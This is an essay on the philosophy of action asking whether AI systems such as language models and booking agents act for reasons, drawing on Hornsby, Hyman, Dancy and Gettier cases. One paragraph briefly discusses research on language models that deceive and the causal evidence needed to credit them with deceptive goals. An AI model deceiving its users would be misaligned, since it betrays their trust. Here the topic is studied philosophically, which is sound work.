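# Whether AI Systems Act for Reasons

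## What does it mean to act for a reason?

To act for a reason is to do something in light of a consideration that one takes to count in favour of doing it. Someone who shuts a window because rain is coming in acts for a reason, but someone who knocks it shut while falling off a chair does not, even though the fall explains why the window closed. The idea goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and since the 1950s it has been a central topic in the philosophy of action, which studies what actions are and how they differ from other events. Philosophers have recently asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) program that turns down a loan or books a flight does so for a reason, or whether its behaviour only has causes.

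The word "reason" has at least three uses here, and they are easily confused. Suppose a woman vacuums her flat at seven in the morning. The flat needs it today and she will be out until late. These facts are normative reasons, because they favour vacuuming now and would do so even if she had never thought of them. But she actually does it because she thinks the noise will annoy her neighbour, who played music until two. That is the consideration she acts on, so it is her motivating reason, whether or not it is a good one. She also slept for only four hours and is in a foul temper. Her bad night helps explain the vacuuming, even if she never thinks about it, and is only an explanatory reason. The example extends one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which distinguishes the three uses by the questions they answer: what favours the action, what the agent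 acted in light of, and why the action happened. A single fact can answer more than one of these questions. If she had vacuumed because she would be out later, that fact would have both favoured and motivated what she did.

The uses differ more when the agent is mistaken. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful, but she has not, so nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity moves him to act, while the fact that he believes in it explains the act. The two are different because Othello broods on what he thinks Desdemona has done, not on his own state of mind. What moves someone and what explains the act can also differ when nobody is mistaken. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, John finds out that Peter has betrayed him and punches Peter. The betrayal is John's motivating reason, while John's knowing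 about it is a further fact that explains the punch.

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) draws a slightly different distinction, between the reasons *why* someone does something and the reasons *for which* they do it. If I oversleep and miss a lecture, my oversleeping is a reason why I missed it, but not a reason for which I missed it, because I didn't consider it and decide on that basis to stay away. If I go to the doctor because I keep oversleeping, my oversleeping is a reason for which I go. So whether a fact is a person's reason for acting depends on the role it plays in their action, not on the fact alone.

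Sandis takes it as obvious that there are reasons why robots behave as they do. Their programming made them respond in certain ways, and something in their surroundings triggered the response. He asks whether robots can also act in light of considerations that they themselves take to favour what they do. A complete causal history of the robot might not answer that question.

Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, illustrates the same distinction with a bridge that collapses because of a structural flaw. There is a reason why it collapsed, but the bridge had no reason to collapse. She attributes the difference to a kind of assessment that applies to people's conduct but not to a bridge's behaviour. We can ask whether a man was justified in going to Beech Street to meet a friend, given what he believed, but we cannot ask whether a bridge was justified in falling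 down. AI systems are harder to classify. People do call a program's loan decision unfair or mistaken. But they also call a thermometer inaccurate, and nobody thinks a thermometer has reasons for its readings, so the fact that people assess a system's output is not enough to show that the system had reasons for it.

A second example of Hornsby's may be more useful for thinking about machines. A man blushes because he believes that a woman has noticed him. The cause is a belief rather than a crack in a girder, but he still has no reason to blush. So information inside a creature can cause it to do something without being its reason for doing it.

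Sandis (2019), in *Are Reasons Like Shampoo?*, goes further and denies that there is any single concept of a reason for action. Philosophers have wanted one thing to be the consideration a person acts on, what motivates them, and what explains the act, like a three-in-one shampoo. But jealousy, for example, can motivate a man without being a consideration he acts on, although the fact that he is jealous might be his reason for seeking help. Sandis expects such one-size-fits-all conceptions to corrupt discussions of AI in particular. Someone who doesn't fully accept this pluralism can still take the practical advice to ask whether a claim that a machine "had a reason" refers to a consideration it acted on, what motivated it, or what explains its act.

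### What a language model does

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a fictional one called SmartCredit, which gives a bank customer named Lucie a credit score of 550, and as a result she doesn't get a mortgage. SmartCredit consists of small units, each of which takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function and passes on the result. The units are arranged in ten layers of 128, and each unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. Each of these roughly 150,000 connections has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, the network receives millions of old credit cases. A program compares each output with the score a human assessor gave and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody has to write a rule about late card payments.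 If the trained network contains anything like such a rule, it is spread across the weights.

A language model is a much larger network that works on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes the probability that each possible token comes next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network has many layers between input and output, and each produces long lists of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity, which researchers can record and change. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that developers typically train a model first to predict the next token and then fine-tune it to act in line with human preferences, using reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rated outputs more likely.

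Two additions make this text predictor look more like an agent. One is the chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. This text becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can, but need not, influence the answer. The other is tool use. The model writes a command, surrounding software carries it out (a search, a payment, a change to a file), and the result comes back as more text. People call a model that works in such a loop an agent, but this use of the word leaves open whether the model acts for reasons.

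It is disputed how far such a system already meets the requirements for acting for reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that all animals capable of planning can also start actions, whereas a language model can produce a deep analysis of what to do and then do nothing. Thinking in terms of reasons and initiating action are therefore separable, and animals have both by an accident of evolution. That seems right, and tools now give language models much of the ability to act that they lacked. The paper also suggests that current models already respond to reasons to some degree, because they could not handle demanding exchanges without tracking what their users want, and that a system able to respond to someone else's reasons might respond to its own as well. This last inference is hasty, because a system could track what another person counts in favour of an act without counting anything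 in favour of an act of its own.

On a common philosophical view, agency is the capacity for actions caused by an agent's beliefs and intentions. Because it is uncertain how to tell whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* uses a behavioural condition instead: a system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. This can be tested, but a system could pass without the test showing which piece of information was responsible for any particular action.

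### Having information and acting on it

The central question is whether a system acts on the information it has that supports what it does, or merely contains that information. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction for decision support systems, which make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. The system has normative reasons available to it if its input data contain accurate information that supports the recommendation. Its motivating reasons are the information it relied on. Here, *ground* means a supporting fact or piece of information that an agent has, whether or not the agent uses it.

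Suppose someone asks an AI agent to move a meeting to a day when the usual room is free. The agent opens the room's calendar and moves the meeting to Thursday. At least four different things may have happened.

The calendar correctly listed the room as free on Thursday, and the agent chose Thursday because the room was free. If machines can know things, the agent acted on a fact it knew. Some philosophers hold that a fact can be someone's reason for acting only if they know it.

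In another case, the calendar was out of date and another team had the room. The agent still relied on the listing, but the listing was false. A person in this position acts on a mere belief, as Othello did. A person also acts on a mere belief when it is true only by luck, as when an out-of-date calendar happens to be right.

Alternatively, the calendar listing was correct and in the model's input, so the agent had a ground for picking Thursday, but the listing did not affect its choice. Perhaps meetings in the model's training text moved to Thursdays more often than to other days, and the model would have picked Thursday whatever the calendar listed.

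The booking may also have had a cause that was not a reason for it. Suppose the model gave "Tuesday" and "Thursday" equal probability and the random draw fell on Thursday. Then, as with the bridge, there is a reason why the booking happened, but the agent had no reason for it.

An idle ground and a random draw can both belong to the same booking, because showing that a piece of information had no effect does not show what produced the booking. Another consideration might have produced it. The woman with the vacuum cleaner had an excellent ground for vacuuming early but acted out of spite. The four bookings also look the same from the outside. Each puts the meeting on Thursday, and in each case an agent asked for its reason could write that the room was free. Changing the calendar entry and checking whether the booking moves would distinguish an idle ground from one in use. It would not distinguish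 a known fact from a belief that was true by luck, or show that the agent took the entry to *favour* anything.

A person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson made such cases famous in 1963. The "because" in "she did it because it would annoy him" must therefore mean more than that she had this reason and it fitted the act. Davidson concluded that a reason for which someone acts must be a cause of the action. Philosophers call the relation between an action and the reason for which it is done *basing*, and they still disagree about what it consists in.

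*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies Davidson's point to language models that deceive. Crediting a model with a deceptive objective of its own requires causal evidence that the objective organises its behaviour, not just a story on which the behaviour would make sense. The paper also raises a difficulty about where goals come from. Training and input together determine a model's response, apart from sampling, which affects the response but supplies no objective. A model that deceives because its instructions contain a deceptive goal therefore gives no sign of having such a goal itself. The warning is fair, but it applies less to the meeting example, since an employee who moves a meeting at the boss's request can still pick Thursday because the room is free.

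Researchers disagree about whether causal use is enough. Baum and colleagues adopt what they call a functional picture, on which a system's motivating reasons are whatever information plays a certain role in determining its output, whether or not the system is aware of favouring anything. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, also defend explaining some outputs by a system's own practical reasons, starting from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects such explanations. The paper argues that, on causal accounts of reasons, it is unclear how the states of an opaque model could amount to treating something as a point in favour. On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation must show the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's own perspective, and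 Graff argues that opaque models lack the recognisable concerns and beliefs this requires.

Hornsby's blushing man suggests that the functional picture needs at least some tightening, because his belief causes his blush but is not a reason for it. Information must therefore do more than cause an output to count as a reason for it. One obvious proposal is that the information must produce the output in a way that depends on its supporting that output. This probably wouldn't satisfy Graff, but it gives experimenters something to look for.

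### Explaining a decision and trusting it

A bank has rejected Lucie's application, and she wants to know what in her history led to the decision. It might have been her income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or some French film fans she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her every input and every step of the calculation, but that wouldn't answer her question. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) sees this as a threat to the claim that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, because the motives for such a right often call for information about reasons, which automated systems may be unable to provide.

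The people who work with these systems have the same need. In Baum and colleagues' main example, a personnel manager called Herbert puts an applicant, April, among his top three because she has good grades from Yale, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without knowing which, Herbert can only choose arbitrarily, and if he follows a biased recommendation in good faith, he is not morally responsible for the discrimination. He needs to know which facts in April's file the system used, and a list of the true and relevant ones would not show him that.

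Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that this is too demanding. They regard the output of common explanation methods, which fit a simple model to a single decision after it is made, as a rationalisation that supplies normative reasons at most. But they think a justification needs only normative reasons. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, and an appeal judge reviews the trial judge's stated grounds without trying to discover the true motives. They conclude that a model can be trusted without an explanation if it is reliable and justifiable.

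This is persuasive for a decision already made. There was a good justification for moving the meeting to Thursday even if the calendar played no part in the decision. The problem comes when the room is taken one Thursday and the agent books it anyway. Babic and colleagues ask for reliability as well as justification, and a few double bookings would soon show that this agent is unreliable. But a track record gives much less protection if the system was never tested on a case where the information it didn't use supported a different decision.

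## Must an agent know a fact to act because of it?

An AI agent might book a room because an out-of-date calendar shows it as free, and the calendar might happen to be right. It seems wrong to say that the agent booked the room because it was free, since the agent would have booked it even if another team had been using it. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that nobody can act because of a fact without knowing it.

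Hornsby's argument for this view starts from two uses of the word "reason". Philosophers who work on ethics usually mean a fact that favours an action. Their use fits the schema "a reason for X to φ was that p", in which X is a person, φ stands for any verb and p for any statement. If Edna is skating on a pond, the fact that the ice in the middle is very thin is a reason for her to keep to the edge. Philosophers of mind usually want to know what moved the agent, and their use fits a different schema: "X had a reason to φ: X believed that p". If Edna believes the ice in the middle is thin, she has a reason in this sense to keep to the edge, even if the ice is actually thick.

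In the schema about belief, as with Othello, the reason is usually what the person believes, not the fact that they believe it. But a man who suspects that he is paranoid might go to a doctor for the reason that he believes someone is following him.

Hornsby keeps both uses of "reason", one for a fact that favours an action and the other for something the agent believes. Sam sets off for Beech Street because Ann has given him the wrong address for a café. There is no reason for him to go there in the first sense, but he has a reason to go in the second. Hornsby also thinks that the second use depends on the first. We understand what it is for Sam to have a reason because we can see that a fact would have favoured his going if Ann had been at Beech Street.

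### True belief is not enough

An obvious proposal about what it takes to act because of a favouring fact, which Hornsby labels (P), combines the two schemas. On this proposal, X φ-d because p if (i) X φ-d because X believed that p, and (ii) the fact that p was a reason for X to φ. Edna seems to meet both conditions. She kept to the edge because she believed the ice was thin, and its being thin was a reason to keep to the edge.

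The problem with (P) is that it doesn't require any connection between Edna's belief and the fact. She could believe that the ice is thin whatever its actual condition, and thin ice favours staying at the edge whether or not she has heard about it.

A normally reliable friend tells Edmund, who is skating, that the ice in the middle is dangerously thin. The friend has no idea whether this is true and just wants to keep him out of the middle. Edmund believes him and keeps to the edge. The ice happens to be thin, so Edmund satisfies both conditions of (P), but Hornsby is surely right that the thinness of the ice is not why he keeps to the edge. If the ice had been a foot thick, the friend would have told him the same thing and he would have skated in the same place.

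Edmund's story is a Gettier case applied to action. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but lack knowledge. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* gives the usual recipe for such cases, in which bad luck would normally make a well-justified belief false, but good luck makes it true after all. For example, Mary looks into the living room, sees a familiar figure in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the room. The man in the chair is her husband's brother, but her husband is dozing in another chair, out of her sight. Mary's belief is true and well justified, but she doesn't know that her husband is in the room. In Edmund's case the bad luck is that his friend doesn't care whether what he tells Edmund is true, and the good luck is that the ice is thin anyway. Edmund's case shows that someone can act on a justified true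 belief without acting because of the fact that makes it true.

Hornsby concludes that the missing condition is knowledge. Cunningham (2020), in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*, states this reasons-knowledge thesis as follows: "Necessarily, if S φs because p then S knows that p." Here "because" introduces the agent's motivating reason, not just any explanation. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, gives a sentence that can be read either way: "Edmund stops skating because he is drunk." The thesis applies only if Edmund has noticed that he is drunk and stops for that reason, not if drink has left him unable to skate.

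The skater example comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle remarked that explaining a skater's caution by what he knows about the ice is different from explaining it by what he believes about the ice. Hornsby builds on this difference by dividing acting on a belief into acting on knowledge and acting on mere belief.

Other examples support the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who bets heavily on a horse called Pegasus because of a hunch. Pegasus wins, but the fact that Pegasus would win did not guide the bet. The gambler's belief was unjustified, but a second example shows that justification would not have been enough. Someone glances at a clock that shows five and leaves for an appointment. It is five, but the clock has stopped. This person was justified in trusting the clock but was right about the time only by luck.

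These examples do not prove the thesis, because the argument from them is, as Cunningham points out, an inference to the best explanation. The thinness of the ice is not why Edmund acts, and his not knowing that it is thin would explain this. But the state of the ice also had no influence on his belief, and perhaps that is the explanation instead.

### Knowledge as an ability

The philosopher John Hyman has defended a stronger claim since 1999, that to know that p is to be able to do, believe or want things for the reason that p. Dougherty (2025), in *Hyman, Ryle, and the Unity of Knowledge*, describes this as the ability to be guided by the fact that p. Hyman reverses the usual order of explanation by starting from what knowledge enables people to do, whereas most philosophers after Gettier looked for an extra condition that would turn a true belief into knowledge.

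The idea has roots in Ryle, who thought of knowing as a capacity to get things right and of believing as a mere tendency. Longworth explains, quoting Ryle, that the answers of a child who can tell the time follow the hands of the clock wherever they point, and are not just sometimes correct. Prades, reviewing Hyman's *Action, Knowledge & Will* (2015), gives the example of Jaime, who goes to church because it will make his mother happy. Anyone who explains his going this way credits him with knowing that it will make her happy. If he had formed the belief irrationally and it turned out to be true, he would still have gone because he believed it, but the truth would not have guided him. Hyman uses this difference to answer Plato's question of why knowledge should be worth more than a belief that is merely true.

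It is less clear which creatures can be guided by facts. Hyman supports the claim that animals know things by citing evidence of reasoning in dogs, primates and some birds. Prades objects that Hyman's account doesn't require this evidence, because a fact might guide a creature that does not reason in any substantial sense. The objection seems fair, since a child can read a clock without going through an argument.

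Hyman's account makes two claims that need separate tests. The first is that anyone who knows that p can act for the reason that p. The second is that only someone who knows that p can do so.

Forgetting is a problem for the claim that knowing a fact gives an agent the ability to act because of it. Suppose a woman knows that her friend lives on the left side of the street but can't recall it as she stands at the corner. She still knows it, but for the moment she cannot turn left for that reason. Hyman could reply that she has the ability and something is blocking it, just as a pianist with a sprained wrist has not lost the ability to play. That reply saves the claim but makes it weaker than it sounds, since a person can have the ability in this sense and still be unable to use the fact when it matters. Longworth concludes that to act for a reason, an agent must exercise a piece of knowledge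 as well as possess it.

John Cook Wilson, who taught at Oxford a generation before Ryle, held a rival view on which knowledge is a different ability. He thought that to know a fact is to be able to bring it to conscious awareness. Longworth illustrates the idea with Aristotle's comparison to sight, which only shows us what is there, though we would hardly move without it. Similarly, knowledge might make facts available to us, while we use them through a separate capacity for acting on reasons. People normally have both, so Hyman and Cook Wilson could agree about nearly every actual person and still disagree about what knowledge is.

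Edmund's case doesn't help decide between them. It suggests that an agent must know a fact to act because of it, but not that knowledge supplies everything else the agent needs. Longworth raises a further point that seems to favour Cook Wilson. If a bridge's closure could not be a driver's reason for avoiding it, that may be because she didn't know it was closed. It would be strange to say that she didn't know because she couldn't act on the closure. If Cook Wilson is right, a creature or machine could in principle know a great deal but lack the capacity to act on any of it.

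Hyman's claim that the ability to act because p requires knowing that p is stronger than the reasons-knowledge thesis, because it covers everyone who can act because p, not only those who do. Longworth shows that the claim does not follow from the thesis by ordinary modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. If A necessarily implies B, then if A is possible, B is possible (in symbols, from □(A → B) one may infer ◇A → ◇B). Applied to the thesis, this yields only that someone who *can* act because p *can* know that p, not that they already know it.

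Timothy Williamson argued in 2018 that a man whose eyes are open can do things because his eyes are closed, since he can close them and will then know that they are closed. So he has the ability now, without the knowledge. Hyman replied that nobody is able to act because p unless p is true, and the man's eyes are open. Longworth points out that a slightly different example avoids this reply. In this example, it is raining, and someone indoors has not noticed but could easily look out of the window. The fact is in place, and only the knowledge is missing. Longworth suggests counting only what a person can do without first changing. The person indoors would first have to look outside, so they have only the capacity to acquire the ability. This seems right, and it requires little change to Hyman's account.

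### When the fact causes the belief

A different kind of Gettier case poses a more serious problem. The thin ice did not help cause Edmund's belief, but *Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?* (Hughes, 2014) appeals to cases in which the fact does cause the belief and the person still lacks knowledge. Hughes argues that such people can act for the reason that p. If so, Hyman's account and the reasons-knowledge thesis are both false.

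Dustin Locke made much the same objection in 2015, using a well-known example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man is driving through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at a real one. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because any of the fakes would have fooled him. Locke argues that the man may still be guided by the fact that it is a barn when he drives towards it.

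Locke also rewrote the skating story. In his version, as Cunningham reports it, Edmund asks his mother about the ice, which she inspected that morning, and she tells him it is too thin. But aliens disguised as perfect copies of her have invaded the house, and any of them would have told him the ice was safe. He asked his real mother only by chance. If the aliens deprive Edmund of knowledge, as the fakes are supposed to deprive the driver, then he does not know that the ice is too thin. Yet he still seems to stay off it because it is too thin.

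Locke's replacement for the thesis is that, necessarily, if someone acts because p, then the fact that p at least partly explains why they believe that p. This gives the expected answer about both skaters. The ice had nothing to do with what the careless friend told Edmund, but it was the reason his mother warned him. Requiring knowledge gives the expected answer only in the case with the friend.

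One reply is that the driver and the second Edmund do know. Cunningham has some sympathy with this, but he grants for the sake of argument that they don't and defends the thesis in other ways. First, he doubts that we have any clear intuition about the alien case. Even when a fact causes an action and the agent regards it as a good reason for that action, the agent may not be acting for that reason. A nervous climber, for example, may think that being nervous is an excellent reason to refuse a climb, when the nerves simply trigger the refusal. Perhaps the ice explains Edmund's behaviour only in this way. But the comparison is weak, because the climber's nerves bypass his judgement, while Edmund learns that the ice is thin, takes this to count against skating and stays off.

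Cunningham's example of a party is better. Gordon wants a gin and tonic and sees a dozen or so glasses that all look right. Only one holds a real gin and tonic, and by chance he picks it up and drinks. He could easily have reasoned the same way about one of the imitations, since he had no means of telling them apart. His action seems to fit the fact by accident, much as Edmund's did when he listened to his friend, so Gordon does not seem to drink *because* the glass contains gin and tonic. Anyone who replies that this kind of luck is harmless must explain why it still prevents Gordon from knowing what is in the glass.

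That is a serious challenge to Hughes and Locke, but they could reply that knowing depends on how easily one could have gone wrong, while acting because of a fact depends on the route from the fact to the action. Gordon's route was a good one because the drink looked like what it was, its look gave him his belief, and the belief led him to drink, with the imitations on either side playing no part.

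Locke's replacement also has problems. Billy takes a bus to Main Street because all the town's coffee houses are there. He knows this because he has seen many of them there and none anywhere else, so the general fact does not explain his belief. Later he packs a case because he has a flight in the morning, which he believes because he remembers booking it. Cunningham argues that in each example Billy acts because of a fact that does not explain why he believes it. Locke could require only that the belief come from facts that make p probable. But then the original Edmund would meet this condition, because the word of a normally reliable friend makes it probable that the ice is thin.

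Cunningham concludes that the reasons-knowledge thesis faces fewer kinds of counterexample than its rival and so remains the best explanation of why the first Edmund fails. This is a poor way to choose between them, because both could be false. Hughes's cases would count against the thesis even if nobody had a replacement for it. Cunningham's explanation of why the second Edmund might seem to act because of the ice is that the ice causes him to stay off, his belief gives him his reason, and we confuse the two. This may be right, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the thesis.

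(P) still fails. Locke agrees with Hornsby that Edmund did not respond to the ice when he listened to his careless friend. To act because of a fact, an agent needs more than a true belief and a fact that favours the action, and the belief must not match the fact by luck. Whether the agent must know the fact depends on cases with misleading surroundings, and on whether those surroundings really prevent the agent from knowing it.

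### Acting on something false

In *Acting in ignorance*, Jonathan Dancy (2011) rejects the arguments for requiring knowledge and holds that someone can act for the reason that p even when p is false. On this view, Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was that she had been unfaithful, although she had not been. If a reason can be false, acting for it cannot require knowing it, because no one can know something false.

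Peter Unger had argued in 1975 that such descriptions are inconsistent. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a speaker says that a man's reason was that a store was about to close, and then adds that it was not about to close. This does sound wrong, though it sounds much better if the speaker inserts "as he thought" when giving the reason. A deeper worry is that a bridge cannot have collapsed because of a flaw it did not have, and it is similarly hard to see how Desdemona's infidelity could explain anything if it never happened. Dancy answers that explanations by reasons are different, and can be correct even when the reason is false. He returned to this claim in *On Knowing One's Reason*, a reply to Unger, Hornsby and Hyman in which he also accepted some changes to his earlier view. *Motivating Reason to Slow the Factive Turn* makes the further claim that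 acting on a falsehood can be rational. This seems right, since someone who hurries to a shop that has changed its opening hours without notice has made no mistake in reasoning.

*Acting for Reasons* (Hyman 2011), a reply to Dancy, distinguishes two ideas of a reason. In one sense, a reason is a premise or assumption from which someone deliberates or acts, so a person can act for the reason that p even if p is false or the person doesn't believe it. A hiker who doesn't expect rain may still plan the day on the assumption that it will rain. In the other sense, a reason is a fact that guides someone, and Hyman argues that a person cannot act for the reason that p in this sense without knowing that p.

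If reasons are premises, Dancy is right that acting for them does not require knowledge. Hornsby can accept this, because she already allows that Sam had a reason to go to Beech Street. Dancy's examples do not undermine her verdict on Edmund, because everyone can agree that Edmund acted on the premise that the ice was thin and still ask whether its thinness guided him. The examples do rule out the inference that an agent who lacks knowledge has no reasons. A machine that knew nothing might still act on premises, as Othello did, but if Hyman is right, no fact would guide it. Hyman's distinction does not help with the fake barns, however, because the driver has a real barn in front of him and it seems to guide him.

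## Is acting on knowledge different in kind from acting on belief?

Sam is walking to Beech Street because he believes that Ann is waiting for him in a café there. She isn't, because the address she gave him was wrong. If she had been there, he would have set out at the same time, taken the same route and said the same thing to anyone who asked why he was going. This suggests that his walk has the same kind of explanation in both cases, which is the common kind view. According to the rival disjunctive view, an action done in response to a known fact (the good case) has a kind of explanation that an action done on a belief that is false or otherwise falls short of knowledge (the bad case) cannot have.

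### What was Sam's reason?

Psychologism is the view that motivating reasons are mental states. On this view, Sam's reason is his belief that Ann is on Beech Street, together with his wish to see her. Davidson held a version of it, on which a reason is a belief paired with a "pro-attitude", roughly a desire. Psychologism easily accounts for actions based on mistaken beliefs, because Sam has the belief even if Ann is somewhere else.

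Psychologism fits less well with what people think about when they decide what to do. Alvarez (2018), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, points out that "his belief" can mean either his believing something or what he believes, so the everyday remark that people act on their beliefs doesn't support psychologism. Othello acts on Desdemona's supposed infidelity, not on his believing in it, which is why he despairs when he learns that she was faithful.

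Dancy adds that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that can favour an action. Ann's being on Beech Street would favour going there, but Sam's state of mind would not. Some philosophers reply that a mental state can meet this requirement if its content matches a favouring fact. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the content of a belief is not itself a mental state. Psychologism is now a minority view.

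Alvarez defends factualism, the view that all reasons are facts, and accepts that Sam therefore has no motivating reason, strictly speaking. On this view, Sam acts on an *apparent* reason, a falsehood that he treats as a fact in favour of the trip. The fact that he believes it is still an explanatory reason, and it makes his walk intelligible in a way that a structural flaw cannot make a bridge's collapse intelligible.

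Hornsby objects that an onlooker who doesn't know where the café is can give Sam's reason just by saying what Sam believes. Alvarez replies that the onlooker knows which consideration moved Sam, but that this leaves open whether it was a reason. The reply seems right. Alvarez compares false reasons to forged paintings. Martin Lang paid £100,000 for what he took to be a Chagall, and when experts declared it a fake, he learned that he had never owned a Chagall, even a bad one.

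A more serious objection to factualism comes from Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath. Bernie and Ernie each order a gin and tonic, but Bernie's glass contains petrol and tonic. The drinks look alike and the bartender describes them the same way, so the two men are equally rational in reaching for their glasses. If acting rationally requires acting for reasons, Bernie's false belief about his glass seems to have given him one. Alvarez answers that acting rationally requires only real *or apparent* reasons, reasonably arrived at. Factualists can easily accept this, since both sides already agree that Bernie can be rational while mistaken about his drink.

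Dancy, who allows reasons to be false, would say that Sam's reason was that Ann was on Beech Street. By 2014 he had given up his earlier, non-factive view, on which a falsehood can itself explain an action. On his later view, the fact that Sam went *for the reason that* Ann was there explains his walk, but Ann's being there does not. Alvarez finds this only slightly less paradoxical than the earlier view. It does remove the worst problem, because a truth now explains the walk, but "for the reason that Ann was there" then means something very close to "because he believed that Ann was there".

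Alvarez denies that the dispute is only about words. If falsehoods can motivate but only truths can favour, then motivating and normative reasons are different sorts of thing, and "reason" may be ambiguous. That would matter for a theory of reasons, but it matters less in Sam's case, because factualists and Dancy can agree on much of what happened. They can agree that no fact about Ann favoured his walk, that he thought one did, and that his believing this explains why he went. They could still disagree about whether the walk would have had a different kind of explanation if Ann had been there.

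### Hornsby's disjunction

A disjunctive theory could be about reasons or about explanations, as Haddock and Macpherson, in *Introduction*, explain. A disjunctive theory of reasons makes Sam's reason a fact about Ann when he is right and a fact about his own belief when he is wrong. Dancy considered this idea and rejected it. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* also rejects a disjunctivism on which motivating reasons are mental states, facts or some combination, depending on the case. Hornsby's theory is different. She thinks that what Sam believes gives him a reason whether or not it is true, and her disjunction, which she labels (DisA), concerns why he acts:

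If an agent did something because it believed that p, then either it did so because it knew that p, and so because p, or it did so because it merely believed that p.

To "merely believe" something is to believe it without knowing it, so anyone who believes something either knows it or merely believes it. That much is trivial, but (DisA) also links acting on knowledge to the fact itself, with the words "and so because p". If Ann is on Beech Street and Sam knows it, he goes there because she is there. Hornsby uses (DisA) to show how someone can act both because of a fact and because of a belief without having two separate reasons, not to define acting for a reason. When Sam acts because Ann is there, that is one way of acting because he believes she is.

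The model for (DisA) is John McDowell's account of perception, which answers an old argument about illusion. It can look to someone as if there is a tomato on the table when there isn't, and they may be unable to tell the difference. So, the argument goes, even when the tomato is there, experience gives them no better reason to believe in it than the illusion would. McDowell calls this the "highest common factor" conception of experience. He grants that perception can mislead us but denies that the evidence it gives us is always as weak as when it misleads. When it looks to someone as if there is a tomato, either they see that there is one, which puts them in a position to know it, or it merely looks that way. Their inability to tell these cases apart doesn't show that their evidence is the same in both.

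Haddock and Macpherson note that McDowell sets a high standard for seeing that something is so. If a room is full of convincing tomato façades, someone looking at the one real tomato may not count as seeing that it is a tomato. The fake-barn cases from the skating debate are therefore a problem here too.

Hornsby connects perception and action with a pair of cases. Maja has read a notice about a child's lost rabbit. In the first case, she sees a rabbit, comes to believe that it is in a certain place, and runs there. In the second, she hallucinates a rabbit, forms the same belief, and runs in the same direction. In both cases, she believes a rabbit is there because it appears to her that one is, and she runs because she believes it. But in the first case, we can also say that she believes it is there because she sees it, that she runs because it is there, and that she runs *towards the rabbit*,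 not just in a certain direction. We could not say these things if a real rabbit merely happened to be where she hallucinated one, because she would be right only by coincidence.

Hornsby also thinks that we understand the hallucinating Maja in terms of the seeing one. It seems to her that she has been shown a rabbit, and we know what that would give her reason to do because we know what a real rabbit would give her reason to do. This is plausible, but it concerns how we make sense of Maja, not how her belief makes her run. We also understand counterfeit coins in terms of genuine ones, but a vending machine that accepts a good counterfeit works just as it does with a real coin. Someone who holds the common kind view can accept Hornsby's point and still think that Maja's belief moves her in the same way in both cases.

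### Same explanation, or same kind of explanation?

Cunningham's *The Formulation of Disjunctivism about ϕ-ing for a Reason* makes this reply precise by separating particular explanations from kinds of explanation. Explanations differ in kind when they depend on different relations between the thing explained and what explains it. If a tree fell because a strong wind hit it, and the left side of a man's face is numb because his dentist gave him an anaesthetic, the two explanations are of the same kind, since both are causal. "The wall is hard because it is made of bricks" is of another kind, since the bricks make up the wall rather than cause it.

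Suppose now that Ann is on Beech Street and Sam knows it. According to what Cunningham treats as the stronger common kind view, "Sam is going because Ann is there" and "Sam is going because he believes that Ann is there" give the same explanation in different words. According to the weaker view, they give different explanations, because only the first brings in Sam's knowledge. But the explanations are still of the same kind, since Sam's knowledge leads him to go only by making it appear to him that Ann is there, and a false belief would have done that just as well.

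A disjunctivist has to deny both views. Cunningham's disjunctivist says that when Sam knows where Ann is, his walk is related to his state of mind in a way that requires knowledge. On this view, the ordinary relation between belief and action, which holds whether an agent knows or merely believes, also holds in Sam's case, because the special relation does.

Hornsby's argument for the disjunctive view starts from the reasons-knowledge thesis. Someone who goes because Ann is there must know that she is there, while someone who goes because they believe she is there need not know it, so the explanations differ. Cunningham accepts the thesis but points out that this refutes only the strong view. Similarly, "the roof came off because a hurricane hit the house" requires a hurricane, while "the roof came off because a strong wind hit the house" doesn't. These are different explanations, but both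 are causal, and the air lifts the roof in the same way whether or not the wind is strong enough to count as a hurricane.

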